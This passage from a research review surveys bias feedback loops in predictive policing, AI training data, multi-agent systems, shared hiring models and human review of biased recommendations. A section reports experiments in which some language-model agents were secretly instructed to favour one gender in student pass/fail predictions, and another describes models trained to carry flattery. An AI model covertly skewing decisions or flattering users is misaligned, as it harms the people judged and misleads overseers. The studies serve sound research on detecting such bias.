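On every measure, PredPol's gaps grew in at least as many settings as any other method's. Yet averaged over the 300 days, PredPol had the smallest racial gap in police share in five settings and the smallest gap relative to crime in six. It also detected the most crime in seven settings. A city that rejected PredPol because of its feedback loop might therefore have adopted a method that also had a feedback loop and had larger gaps, at least for the first year. Semsar and colleagues warn that the ranking could change over a longer period.

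The direction of the shift depended on which crimes were in the data. With aggravated assaults, PredPol moved officers towards Black neighbourhoods, but with all crimes it moved them towards White neighbourhoods in most settings. Where a racial gap in policing shrank, officers were moving towards the group that began with fewer police. Such a gap could close and then reverse.

These results weaken the urn model as a forecast. Its extreme outcome occurs only if crime rates stay constant and residents report no crimes. In Baltimore, crime shifted between neighbourhoods during the year, and amplification could subside and resume. The model still explains why discovered crime is a poor guide to actual crime, but it cannot predict which neighbourhoods will gain patrols or how quickly.

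The Baltimore study made three simplifying assumptions: that the police database listed every crime, that all neighbourhoods reported crime at the same rate, and that patrols do not deter crime. All eight settings also included feedback, so some trends may reflect changes in crime rather than the feedback loop.

### How little field data there is

The urn results are mathematical proofs about a simplified city, and the Oakland and Baltimore results come from simulations. Evidence from actual police work is scarce. Semsar and colleagues list studies of real-world performance from only Los Angeles, Kent and Memphis.

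In the Los Angeles trial, human analysts chose the patrol areas on some days and an algorithm chose them on others. The racial pattern of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. But a feedback loop builds up over months, and the trial did not examine whether patrols became more concentrated with long use. Comparing the algorithm with human analysts also could not reveal a bias that both shared.

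However, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites an investigation by the news outlet The Markup, which found that predictive mapping systems in use in the United States often made orders of magnitude more predictions for neighbourhoods that were not predominantly white. A feedback loop could cause this disparity, but so could the original records or real differences in crime. To isolate the loop, researchers would need to follow similar districts with and without the software for years, using a measure of crime that does not depend on patrols.

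### Models that train on other models' output

Generative models can create a loop without making any decisions about people. Users post a model's text and images online, and developers collect them as training data for later models. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), Taori and Hashimoto give a condition under which this does little harm. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. If each newly trained model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ, then:

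total amplification ≤ (m + k) ÷ m × δ

The limit is 2δ if the model labels half of the new examples and 5δ if it labels 80%. Amplification therefore stays bounded over any number of rounds, provided people keep supplying some of the data. The size of δ depends largely on how the model chooses its answers. As with the interview decisions in the last section, sampling answers in proportion to their probability preserves a gap, while always giving the most likely answer can widen it. Later models in the loop then learn from the wider gap.

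Taori and Hashimoto tested this with images of animals and objects, half of which were dogs. After 90 rounds, the share that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 points when the model supplied 80% of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Gender labels were much less stable. For activities in which about 70% of the people in the data were women, the share labelled as women reached 97% and 95%, respectively, after 16 rounds. The first model, trained only on human labels, had already labelled 90% as women, so most of the increase came from ordinary training, and feedback added five to seven points.

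Feedback can also make a trait less common. In the same study, 23% of the sentences in a dataset were toxic, but only 14.5% of a language model's completions were. After 13 rounds of feedback, that rate was unchanged for a model that sampled its words and had fallen to 11.5% for one that searched for the most likely sentence.

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) removed most of the human input by training chains of classifiers in which each model labelled the data for the next. On two datasets of coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10–15% over 40 generations and the gaps between groups widened. In a chain of models that generated faces, the smaller gender group eventually disappeared from the output. Using real data for half of the training slowed the decline considerably.

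The researchers also rebalanced each training batch towards equal numbers from every combination of group and label. For the chains of classifiers, this reduced unfairness on three of four datasets but failed on the fourth, where the image generator produced too few adequate faces of most racial groups. They also found that testing each classifier against its predecessor's labels was misleading. Accuracy appeared to be nearly 100% and fairness nearly perfect, because the predecessor's errors were counted as correct answers.

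A single round of generated data has less predictable effects. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, replaced 20% to 100% of the real images in training sets with generated ones. Bias rose on some measures and fell on others. They suggest that the generated images sometimes repeated biases already in the data, and blurry faces may have kept models from learning demographic features.

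Recent studies of language models also differ on how readily bias grows. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small model on biographies it had written. The model either completed real biographies from their openings or wrote new biographies after seeing three examples. Each round of training started from either the previous model or an earlier one. They then measured how differently the model recognised the professions of men and women from real biographies.

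| How the model wrote, and how training proceeded | Gap score before the loop | Highest | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing openings, continued | 13.18 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Completing openings, restarted | 13.18 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Following examples, continued | 13.18 | 18.82 | 13.45 |
| Following examples, restarted | 13.18 | 19.66 | 18.90 |

The gap grew in all four cases, but in one it then fell nearly to its starting level. In that case, the model's score on a general knowledge test had also fallen, from 42% to 25%. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting weakens the effect, but this is true only of the models that completed openings. They also found that the gap grew while perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, kept improving, so a developer who tracked only perplexity would have missed the problem. However, they measured perplexity on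 each round's training text, and the model had written more and more of that text itself.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, such as flattery or cynicism about people, and trained each new model on its predecessor's output. The trait usually persisted or faded, and rarely grew. When the output took the form of documents, the trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials, and small changes in the amount of data could turn growth into decline. The trait grew reliably when the researchers kept training one model to prefer its own latest answers to those of the original model. This growth mostly vanished when they restarted from the original model in each round.

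Roe and colleagues studied personas and beliefs, so their results may not carry over to gaps between groups. By contrast, Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* reports that the political slant of GPT-2, an older language model, grew with every round despite three attempts to stop it. All these studies are laboratory experiments with deliberately built loops, so they don't show how much the generated text already online has changed the biases of commercial models.

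### Bias that passes between AI agents

When several language-model agents work on one case, an agent's output can affect the next agent's judgement immediately, without any retraining. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents predict whether school students would pass or fail. They planted a bias by secretly instructing some agents to favour one gender in borderline cases. The experiment therefore shows how a bias spreads, but not how often one arises. They measured the effect against the same system without the instruction:

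bias shift = fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate + rise in the other group's predicted failure rate

In one arrangement, an agent summarised patterns in the data for a second agent, which made the prediction. In four of five models tested on a mathematics dataset of 395 students, instructing both agents to favour girls produced a larger shift than instructing only the predicting agent. The increase was often small. For Gemini 3, the most susceptible model, the shift rose from 0.476 to 0.497.

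Another arrangement added a conventional statistical model. The system used the statistical model's answer when it agreed with the predicting agent's, and a third agent judged the cases where they differed. When only the predicting agent was biased, this arrangement reduced the average shift by 74%. The table compares the sum of the shifts from biasing each of the three agents separately with the shift from biasing all three at once.

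| Model | Sum of the separate shifts | Shift with all three biased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen 3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that agents working together can amplify bias by more than the sum of their separate effects. In this test, that happened with two of the five models, and by a wide margin only with Gemini 3. They attribute it to the rule that sends disagreements to a judge. Biased agents contradict the statistical model more often, so more cases go to a judge with the same bias.

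## What happens when many organisations use the same model

Suppose ten employers each reject 40% of applicants, and one person applies to all ten. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all of them reject this person is 0.4 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10,000. If they all use the same model with the same threshold, the chance is 40%, because anyone rejected by one employer is rejected by all of them. The average applicant gets four rejections in both cases, so a test of selection rates at any one employer would find no difference between them.

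Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models. The term is an analogy with farming, where a single disease can ruin every field planted with the same crop. Systemic rejection occurs when every organisation a person applies to rejects them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) mentions the worry that a shared algorithm could lock some applicants out of the market, but its main result is a proof that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of the people employers hire, even when the algorithm is more accurate than any employer's own staff.

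In one model of hiring, two firms choose in random order, each hiring one person from the same pool. Each firm takes the highest-ranked candidate still available, using either its own staff's ranking or a shared algorithm's. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, which has the same mistakes, whereas if each uses its own staff, the second firm benefits from a separate ranking.

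For example, suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. Suppose also that each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 if staff produce it and by 0.46 if the algorithm does, so the algorithm is slightly more accurate. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Other firm uses its own staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
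| Firm uses its own staff | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and each gets 2.236. Each would have got 2.241 if both had relied on their own staff.

The loss in this example is tiny, and such losses are limited in size. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms freely choose their sources of advice, the total value of their hires is at least half the best achievable. The proof assumes that every source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The guarantee weakens as advice becomes more systematically biased, and it covers only the value of the people hired, not what happens to those left out.

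Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that employers who hire only people who enjoy puns do not usually wrong the people they reject, because employers have no general duty to choose sensibly. But if one system applies an arbitrary rule across an industry, it can shut a person out of a large share of jobs, and harm on that scale needs a justification. A system could do this while treating every protected group equally, since the people it misjudges may have nothing else in common. Creel and Hellman extend the argument to different algorithms based on the same data, so it also covers a vendor that builds many models from one set of tests.

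### One vendor and 156 employers

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied pymetrics, a vendor whose hiring software is used by many employers. Its records let them track the same person's applications to different employers, which earlier studies of hiring software could not do. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022.

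Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played from how random people in its database did. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5, on average 58% of applicants. Each position attracted about 2,400 applications, so employers probably rejected most of those it didn't recommend without reading their applications.

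The vendor's researchers had pooled results from all positions and found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny. The new study reproduced that finding, then tested each position separately because US guidelines applied the four-fifths rule to each job.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Ratio to white rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |
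| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |

The researchers flagged a position only if it failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant. Hundreds of tests will produce some significant results by chance, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6%.

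The pooled figures look acceptable because the large disparities were concentrated in the 82 positions, which received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, about a quarter of all the applications Black applicants submitted. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of the applications would have passed, which implies an average gap of 29 percentage points. The same shortfall is only 7.5 points when averaged over all applications from Black applicants. The models would have failed the pooled test only if the selection rate for Black applicants had been nearly 12 points below the rate for white applicants. Pooling can also hide disparities that run in opposite directions. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. New York City's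 guidance on mandatory bias audits nevertheless appears to merge data from different employers.

The vendor had tried to remove bias from every model. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers had inspected seven of the models and confirmed that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how the vendor developed its models, so they cannot explain why the effort failed for some positions. Applicants for those jobs may have played the games differently from the people on whom the vendor had checked the models.

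A model used by only one employer could also produce these disparities, so they are not in themselves an effect of monoculture. When employers share a vendor, the same group may be more likely to encounter them repeatedly. In the study, 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of the 82 positions, but there are no equivalent figures for employers that used other vendors or no software.

### People whom every model rejected

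The evidence on systemic rejection comes from the minority who applied more than once. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% received no recommendation. Of the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4% (about 20 people) received none. If every position had independently rejected the average share of applicants (41.8%), about 3% of the first group and 0.02% of the second would have received none.

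Some positions reject far more people than others, so the study used a more careful baseline:

expected systemic rejection = average over applicants of (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ)

Here each r is the share of applicants rejected at one of the k positions the person applied to. Someone who applied to positions that reject 30%, 50% and 60% of applicants would have a 9% chance of being rejected from all three. The actual rate of systemic rejection was above this baseline for every number of applications the researchers examined.

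Few of these people were assessed by exactly the same model twice, because only 42 models served more than one employer and applicants seldom applied to two employers that shared one. But the vendor stored each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for new applications. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to different models giving similar weight to the same stored results.

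They also had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, 939 of whom had usable results. Each of them got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people apply to only some employers, so the researchers limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones that person had actually faced. It then took 25 applications to bring the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

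### The comparison with other employers

Employers who agree about what makes a good worker will reject the same applicants more often than if their decisions were independent, even if they share no software. Bommasani and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in an earlier experiment. Kline, Rose and Walters had sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, randomly assigning distinctively Black or white names (*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, 2022). Employers responded to about 24% of the applications by contacting the applicant.

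| Applications per fictitious person | Expected to fail everywhere | Failed everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Overall, these results were statistically indistinguishable from what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

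The comparison is weaker than it looks, however. The experiment's résumés were designed to be about equally appealing, and the reanalysis treated two résumés as the same person if they shared a name and traits such as race, age group and club memberships, even if they differed in other ways. Employers therefore had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants vary in ability, so any competent screening would reject some of them repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of applicants' quality or of how well the models select good workers. Their data show that one vendor's models rejected the same people more often than expected by chance, but not how many of those rejections were mistakes.

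The experiment is more informative about how bias varies between employers. Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average, but Kline and colleagues estimate that a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so there was almost no gender gap on average. An applicant who met bias at one company could therefore often find less of it at another. Some of these employers probably used screening software too, so the results probably reflect both human and software decisions. But the racial gap was similar whichever outside provider ran a company's hiring website, which suggests that software did not cause the differences between companies.

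Kline and colleagues also estimate that employers discriminated against Black names in at least 7% of the jobs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 10.6% of pymetrics positions, because it is a minimum estimate of unequal treatment of comparable résumés. The 10.6% counts positions with unequal selection rates among real applicants, who may have differed in other ways.

The pymetrics figures have other limits. About 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this led them to undercount adverse impact, partly because they could not test positions where too few applicants had reported their race. They observed recommendations, not hires, and clients used the recommendations in different ways. Pymetrics' game-based tests may also behave differently from software that reads résumés.

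### Ten language models with a shared bias

Employers increasingly use large language models to read job applications, and the models come from many developers. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested whether models from ten developers would still reject the same people. They compared each model's base version, which is trained only to predict text, with its post-trained version, which is trained further to be more useful, for example by imitating good answers.

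Each test consisted of a job vacancy and two short applicant profiles, and the model had to choose one person to interview. The researchers built the profiles from real career data for 76 occupations that usually require a degree. They then changed the name and graduation year on one profile to signal each of eight combinations of race, sex and age. Each model received every version 20 times, with the order of the two profiles reversed in half the trials.

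A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them in fewer than half of the trials. If the models were unrelated and each was equally likely to favour either candidate, about 1% of candidates would meet this definition. If the models were identical, about half would.

| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Systemically excluded, all candidates | 5.6% | 17.3% |
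| Least excluded of the eight groups | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded of the eight groups | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| Variation in choices explained by qualifications | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| Variation explained by race, sex and age | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Exclusion rose mostly because the models' assessments of qualifications became more similar. After post-training, their choices depended more on how closely a person's job titles, degree and skills matched the vacancy. Employers would usually want that, but the researchers measured the match by similarity of wording and had no information about job performance.

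Post-training also made the models more biased against older applicants. It lowered the chance of selection for people over 45, relative to those under 35, by a further 3.6 percentage points on average. This relative chance fell in eight of the ten models, and all ten post-trained versions disfavoured older people, by 1 to 13 points. On average, the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. They tended to favour Black and female applicants slightly. The gap between the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 points, but the ratio of their exclusion rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8 because exclusion rose for everyone.

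One developer had published versions of its model from several stages of post-training. The model's age penalty doubled, from 5 to 10 points, during the stage in which it learned to imitate example answers. The weight it gave to qualifications increased most at the same stage, so removing that training would also undo much of the improvement in selection.

The 17.3% is not an estimate of exclusion in the labour market. When Bone and colleagues asked the models to rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion ranged from 47% to 55% across groups among the post-trained models, but was less than 1% among the base models. The bias against older people appeared again, but the amount of exclusion depended heavily on how the question was asked. The profiles were also much shorter than real résumés, and all ten models were small enough to run on a single processor.

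### Whether a shared model leaves more people without work

In the example of ten employers, a shared model appeared to exclude thousands of times as many people as separate models did. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that such examples overlook how many jobs employers have to fill. If ten employers have one job each, they will hire ten people whether or not they share a ranking. With a shared ranking, the first employer hires the top candidate and each later employer hires the next one available, so rejection by one employer does not imply rejection by all. Sharing a model changes who goes without a job, but not how many people do. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that passing a first screen is worth much to someone who never gets hired.

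The pymetrics data contain no hires, so they cannot settle this. They suggest, though, that employers would seldom reach the people at the bottom of the ranking. The average position had about 1,400 recommended applicants, so an employer had little reason to consider the 1,000 who were not recommended. The same people might keep missing out even if the total number of jobs stayed the same. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a mixture of algorithms can also leave the same people jobless year after year, and that a good algorithm would respond when a person gains experience or qualifications. But someone pymetrics rejected could not improve their game results for 330 days.

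In the language-model experiment, one of two candidates won an interview in every trial, so the number of interviews was fixed. Exclusion still tripled because the same candidates kept losing. However, the experiment measured exclusion from interviews rather than from jobs. A person can attend ten interviews but usually accepts only one job, and the experiment did not let employers turn to the second candidate if the first took another job. Employers might also adapt. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) shows that outcomes can improve greatly when firms use a shared algorithm's output strategically instead of just following its recommendations.

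Hedden and Raghavan find no general answer to whether monoculture is worse for protected groups. If every available algorithm ranked one group or another last, sharing one would guarantee that some group was shut out, while a mixture might leave every group with some jobs. If no algorithm were that biased, a shared one could not exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could through an unlucky combination of rankings. The evidence from both studies lies between these extremes. Black applicants faced adverse impact at about a tenth of the pymetrics positions tested, so they had alternatives even with a single vendor. Among the language models, an older applicant would have met a penalty from every developer's post-trained model, so choosing a different supplier would have offered little protection.

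Hedden and Raghavan accept that a mixture of algorithms provides more information than a single one. In their simulations, firms with independent algorithms hired better people than firms sharing one equally accurate algorithm. Independent algorithms also gave more candidates a chance to prove themselves, which reduces the problem of lenders never learning that rejected borrowers would have repaid. Firms hired the best people when they shared an algorithm that combined all the independent estimates, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone could build one in practice.

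They also argue that discrimination is easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many. The pymetrics study partly supports this, because one company held comparable records for 156 employers. But the researchers needed the company's permission to see those records, and the company had missed the disparities in its own pooled analysis.

The argument about fixed places applies to jobs and college admissions, and roughly to loans, but not to fraud investigations. One agency investigating a claimant does not stop another from doing the same, so if ten agencies used the same model, a person it wrongly flagged could face ten investigations.

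## Whether human reviewers correct a biased system

In many organisations, a system makes a recommendation and a recruiter or caseworker makes the decision. The organisation assumes that this person will notice and correct a biased recommendation. EU law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and most employers say they practise it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

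Human review can fail in opposite ways. Some reviewers rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them, a tendency called automation bias. Others distrust algorithms and may override a fair recommendation to suit their own prejudices. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is.

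### Choosing between equally qualified applicants

Wilson and colleagues recruited 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 jobs, half of them well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper. In each trial, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded trials in which participants chose him. Every remaining choice therefore included two people from one racial group and one from the other.

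The researchers simulated the AI's advice. For moderate bias, they copied the rates at which three real language models had favoured white applicants, or reversed those rates. Severely biased advice recommended everyone from one racial group and nobody from the other.

| Advice | Advice favouring white applicants, well-paid jobs | Mostly white choices, well-paid jobs | Advice favouring white applicants, poorly paid jobs | Mostly white choices, poorly paid jobs |
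|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.3% | | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, towards white applicants | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate, towards non-white applicants | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe, towards white applicants | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe, towards non-white applicants | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. With moderately biased advice, their choices closely matched the AI's. They resisted severe bias a little, but still chose in line with it 85% to 91% of the time. Rating the advice as poor gave limited protection. When the AI severely favoured non-white applicants, participants who rated its advice as poor still made mostly white choices for well-paid jobs 44.6 percentage points less often.

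The experiment shows that advice influences people, but it was not a good test of whether they can spot a mistake. The four main applicants were equally qualified, so following the advice never meant choosing a worse one. Each participant also saw only one moderately biased set of recommendations, so they could not see a pattern that exists only across many cases. Recruiters have the same difficulty if they see one vacancy at a time and nobody shows them the totals.

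Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and employers often use such tests in bias training. These participants' preference for Black or Hispanic applicants for well-paid jobs was about 13 points higher than that of the others. The University of Washington announced that bias had "dropped 13%", but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Task order mattered overall in combination with job status, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Participants' test scores also did not predict their choices.

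### Professionals who were paid for good choices

In a larger experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

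About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "generic" system that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest received advice from a "fair" system that left out both traits but still used income, which can be a proxy for them. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

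Participants followed both systems equally often, but not very closely. Even when a system graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

This weak influence still changed which gender was at a disadvantage. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those with the generic system favoured men, and those with the fair system favoured neither. All three groups favoured Germans. Participants' own stated preferences affected their choices about equally whether they used the fair system, the generic system or no system.

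The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. A reviewer might therefore notice a biased recommendation and leave it in place because it suits the employer. The interviews covered only 13 volunteers, so they don't establish how common this is. The interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a system, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

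People followed the advice to different degrees in the two experiments. Wilson and colleagues' participants had little time, no money at stake and no difference in merit to guide them. The professionals in the other experiment could see real differences between applicants and had a financial reason to choose well. So neither percentage is a good forecast for a particular workplace. But in both experiments people's choices shifted in the direction of the system's bias, even among professionals whom the researchers had warned, and that result is more likely to carry over to real work.

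### Recruiters and judges at work

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, who search a CV database for people to contact about a vacancy. A recommender system first listed 100 candidates. Recruiters could consult or skip the list, and could then run their own searches. The data cover 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. The impact ratios below compare women with men, counting everyone with an available CV.

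| Candidates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|
| Top of the system's list | 0.70 |
| Contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| All contacted by recruiters who consulted the list | 0.85 |
| Found by searching after consulting the list | 0.88 |

Recruiters narrowed the system's gender gap but did not close it. For the vacancies where they consulted the list, the ratio was 0.71 at the top of the list and 0.79 among the people they contacted from it, so their choice of which vacancies to use the list for does not fully explain the narrowing. Women's share also rose at each step from viewing a candidate to contacting one, which Kaya and Bogers attribute to closer scrutiny.

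They also conclude that people and AI together produce fairer results than either alone. The evidence for this is weaker because recruiters chose when to consult the list, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may therefore be due to differences between the vacancies. The ratios also don't show how many suitable women were available for each job.

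Two features of the work at Jobindex may explain why its recruiters did better than the reviewers in the experiments. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, so recruiters had less opportunity to act on a preference. They could also look for candidates the system had left out, which a manager who receives only a shortlist cannot do.

Reviewers can also add their own bias. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds that judges often override algorithmic advice. It describes a sentencing study by Stevenson and Doleac in which race helped predict when judges departed from the advice, and Black defendants received longer sentences. The review suggests that judges' bias may be the cause, but the correlation does not prove this.

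### How people adopt a system's bias

The effect of a biased system can outlast the decision it advises on. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment in which 50 people saw brief displays of 12 faces and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the displays were more sad. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on the participants' answers and had a new group of 50 people work with it.

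| Who judged the displays | Judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% |
| Model trained on the first group's answers | 65.3% |
| New group, before working with the model | 49.9% |
| New group, first block with the model | 50.7% |
| New group, last block with the model | 61.4% |

The new group judged each display before seeing the model's answer to it, and the table counts only those initial judgements. The participants had therefore learned to see the faces as sadder, rather than copying the model's answers. When another group saw answers from people instead, their judgements did not change significantly. The label also affected judgements, as participants who believed that the model was a person reached only 55.3% in the last block.

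Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with a social stereotype. They showed participants pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Before and after seeing the pictures, participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces of different races and genders. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% afterwards. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead had no such rise.

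People can learn good judgement from a system in the same way. In a task with moving dots, working with an accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Participants believed a biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one, but its measured influence was just as large.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports that people who had done a simulated medical task with a biased system kept making the same errors when they later worked without it. The experiments were short, so it is unclear whether a recruiter would still have the bias months later.

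If a biased tool's influence on reviewers lasts, it creates a feedback loop through their judgement. Suppose a hiring tool scores group B too low, and recruiters who use it begin to rate people from group B lower too. Their decisions then become training labels for the tool's next version. An employer that compared the tool's scores with the recruiters' ratings would find close agreement and might mistake this for independent confirmation that the tool is accurate.

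*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that biases compound in this way from one generation of models to the next. The experiments support each step but not yet the whole cycle. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second model on the judgements of people influenced by the first, so they could not measure whether the bias would keep growing or level off.

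### Warnings, explanations and other help for reviewers

Warning reviewers that an AI system can make mistakes may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports experiments in which participants classified tissue samples with a system that was consistently wrong about one type of sample, and later worked without it. Those who had been warned took on less of the system's bias. However, the warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not stop the generic system from biasing professionals against women. One difference is that a tissue sample has a correct classification, while people may disagree about whom to hire.

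Another option is to change what reviewers see. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared two designs in an experiment with 290 people. One gave a recommendation, and the other, called hypothesis-driven, helped people weigh the evidence for and against a possible answer. Performance was the same with both, but people who received recommendations accepted weaker evidence, which changed the kinds of errors they made. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. Experts were as susceptible as novices.

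The evidence that explaining a system's bias helps reviewers correct it is weaker than it first appears. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people without legal expertise decided whether to grant parole. They decided some cases alone, some with AI advice, and some with both advice and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers measured the gap between each participant's treatment of Black and white candidates and found it was smallest with the chart.

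However, participants decided different numbers of cases in each condition. With only four candidates of each race, one extra denial creates a gap of 25 percentage points, so chance alone produces large gaps, which shrink as cases are added. The last column shows the average gap for people who decide every case by tossing a coin.

| Condition | Cases per person | Average racial gap in parole denials | Average gap from coin tosses |
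|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| AI advice | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| AI advice and chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

The gaps that Daish and colleagues found are almost exactly what chance would produce, although they had run a simulation beforehand and judged that the different numbers of cases would not distort the results. The gaps are therefore not evidence that the chart made anyone fairer. The chart also did not significantly reduce how often people agreed with the AI (58.9% without the chart and 56.6% with it), and participants found the tool harder to use.

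*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, proposes a more informative experiment comparing people who work alone, people who see a prediction, people who also see the evidence behind it, and people whose system leaves uncertain cases to them or asks for more information. The review also calls for randomised interfaces and for records of how long reviewers take, how often they correct the system and how serious the remaining errors are. To measure bias as well, researchers would need to give every group the same number of cases and include applicants whose merit they already know.

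## What ethics principles require and whether they change practice

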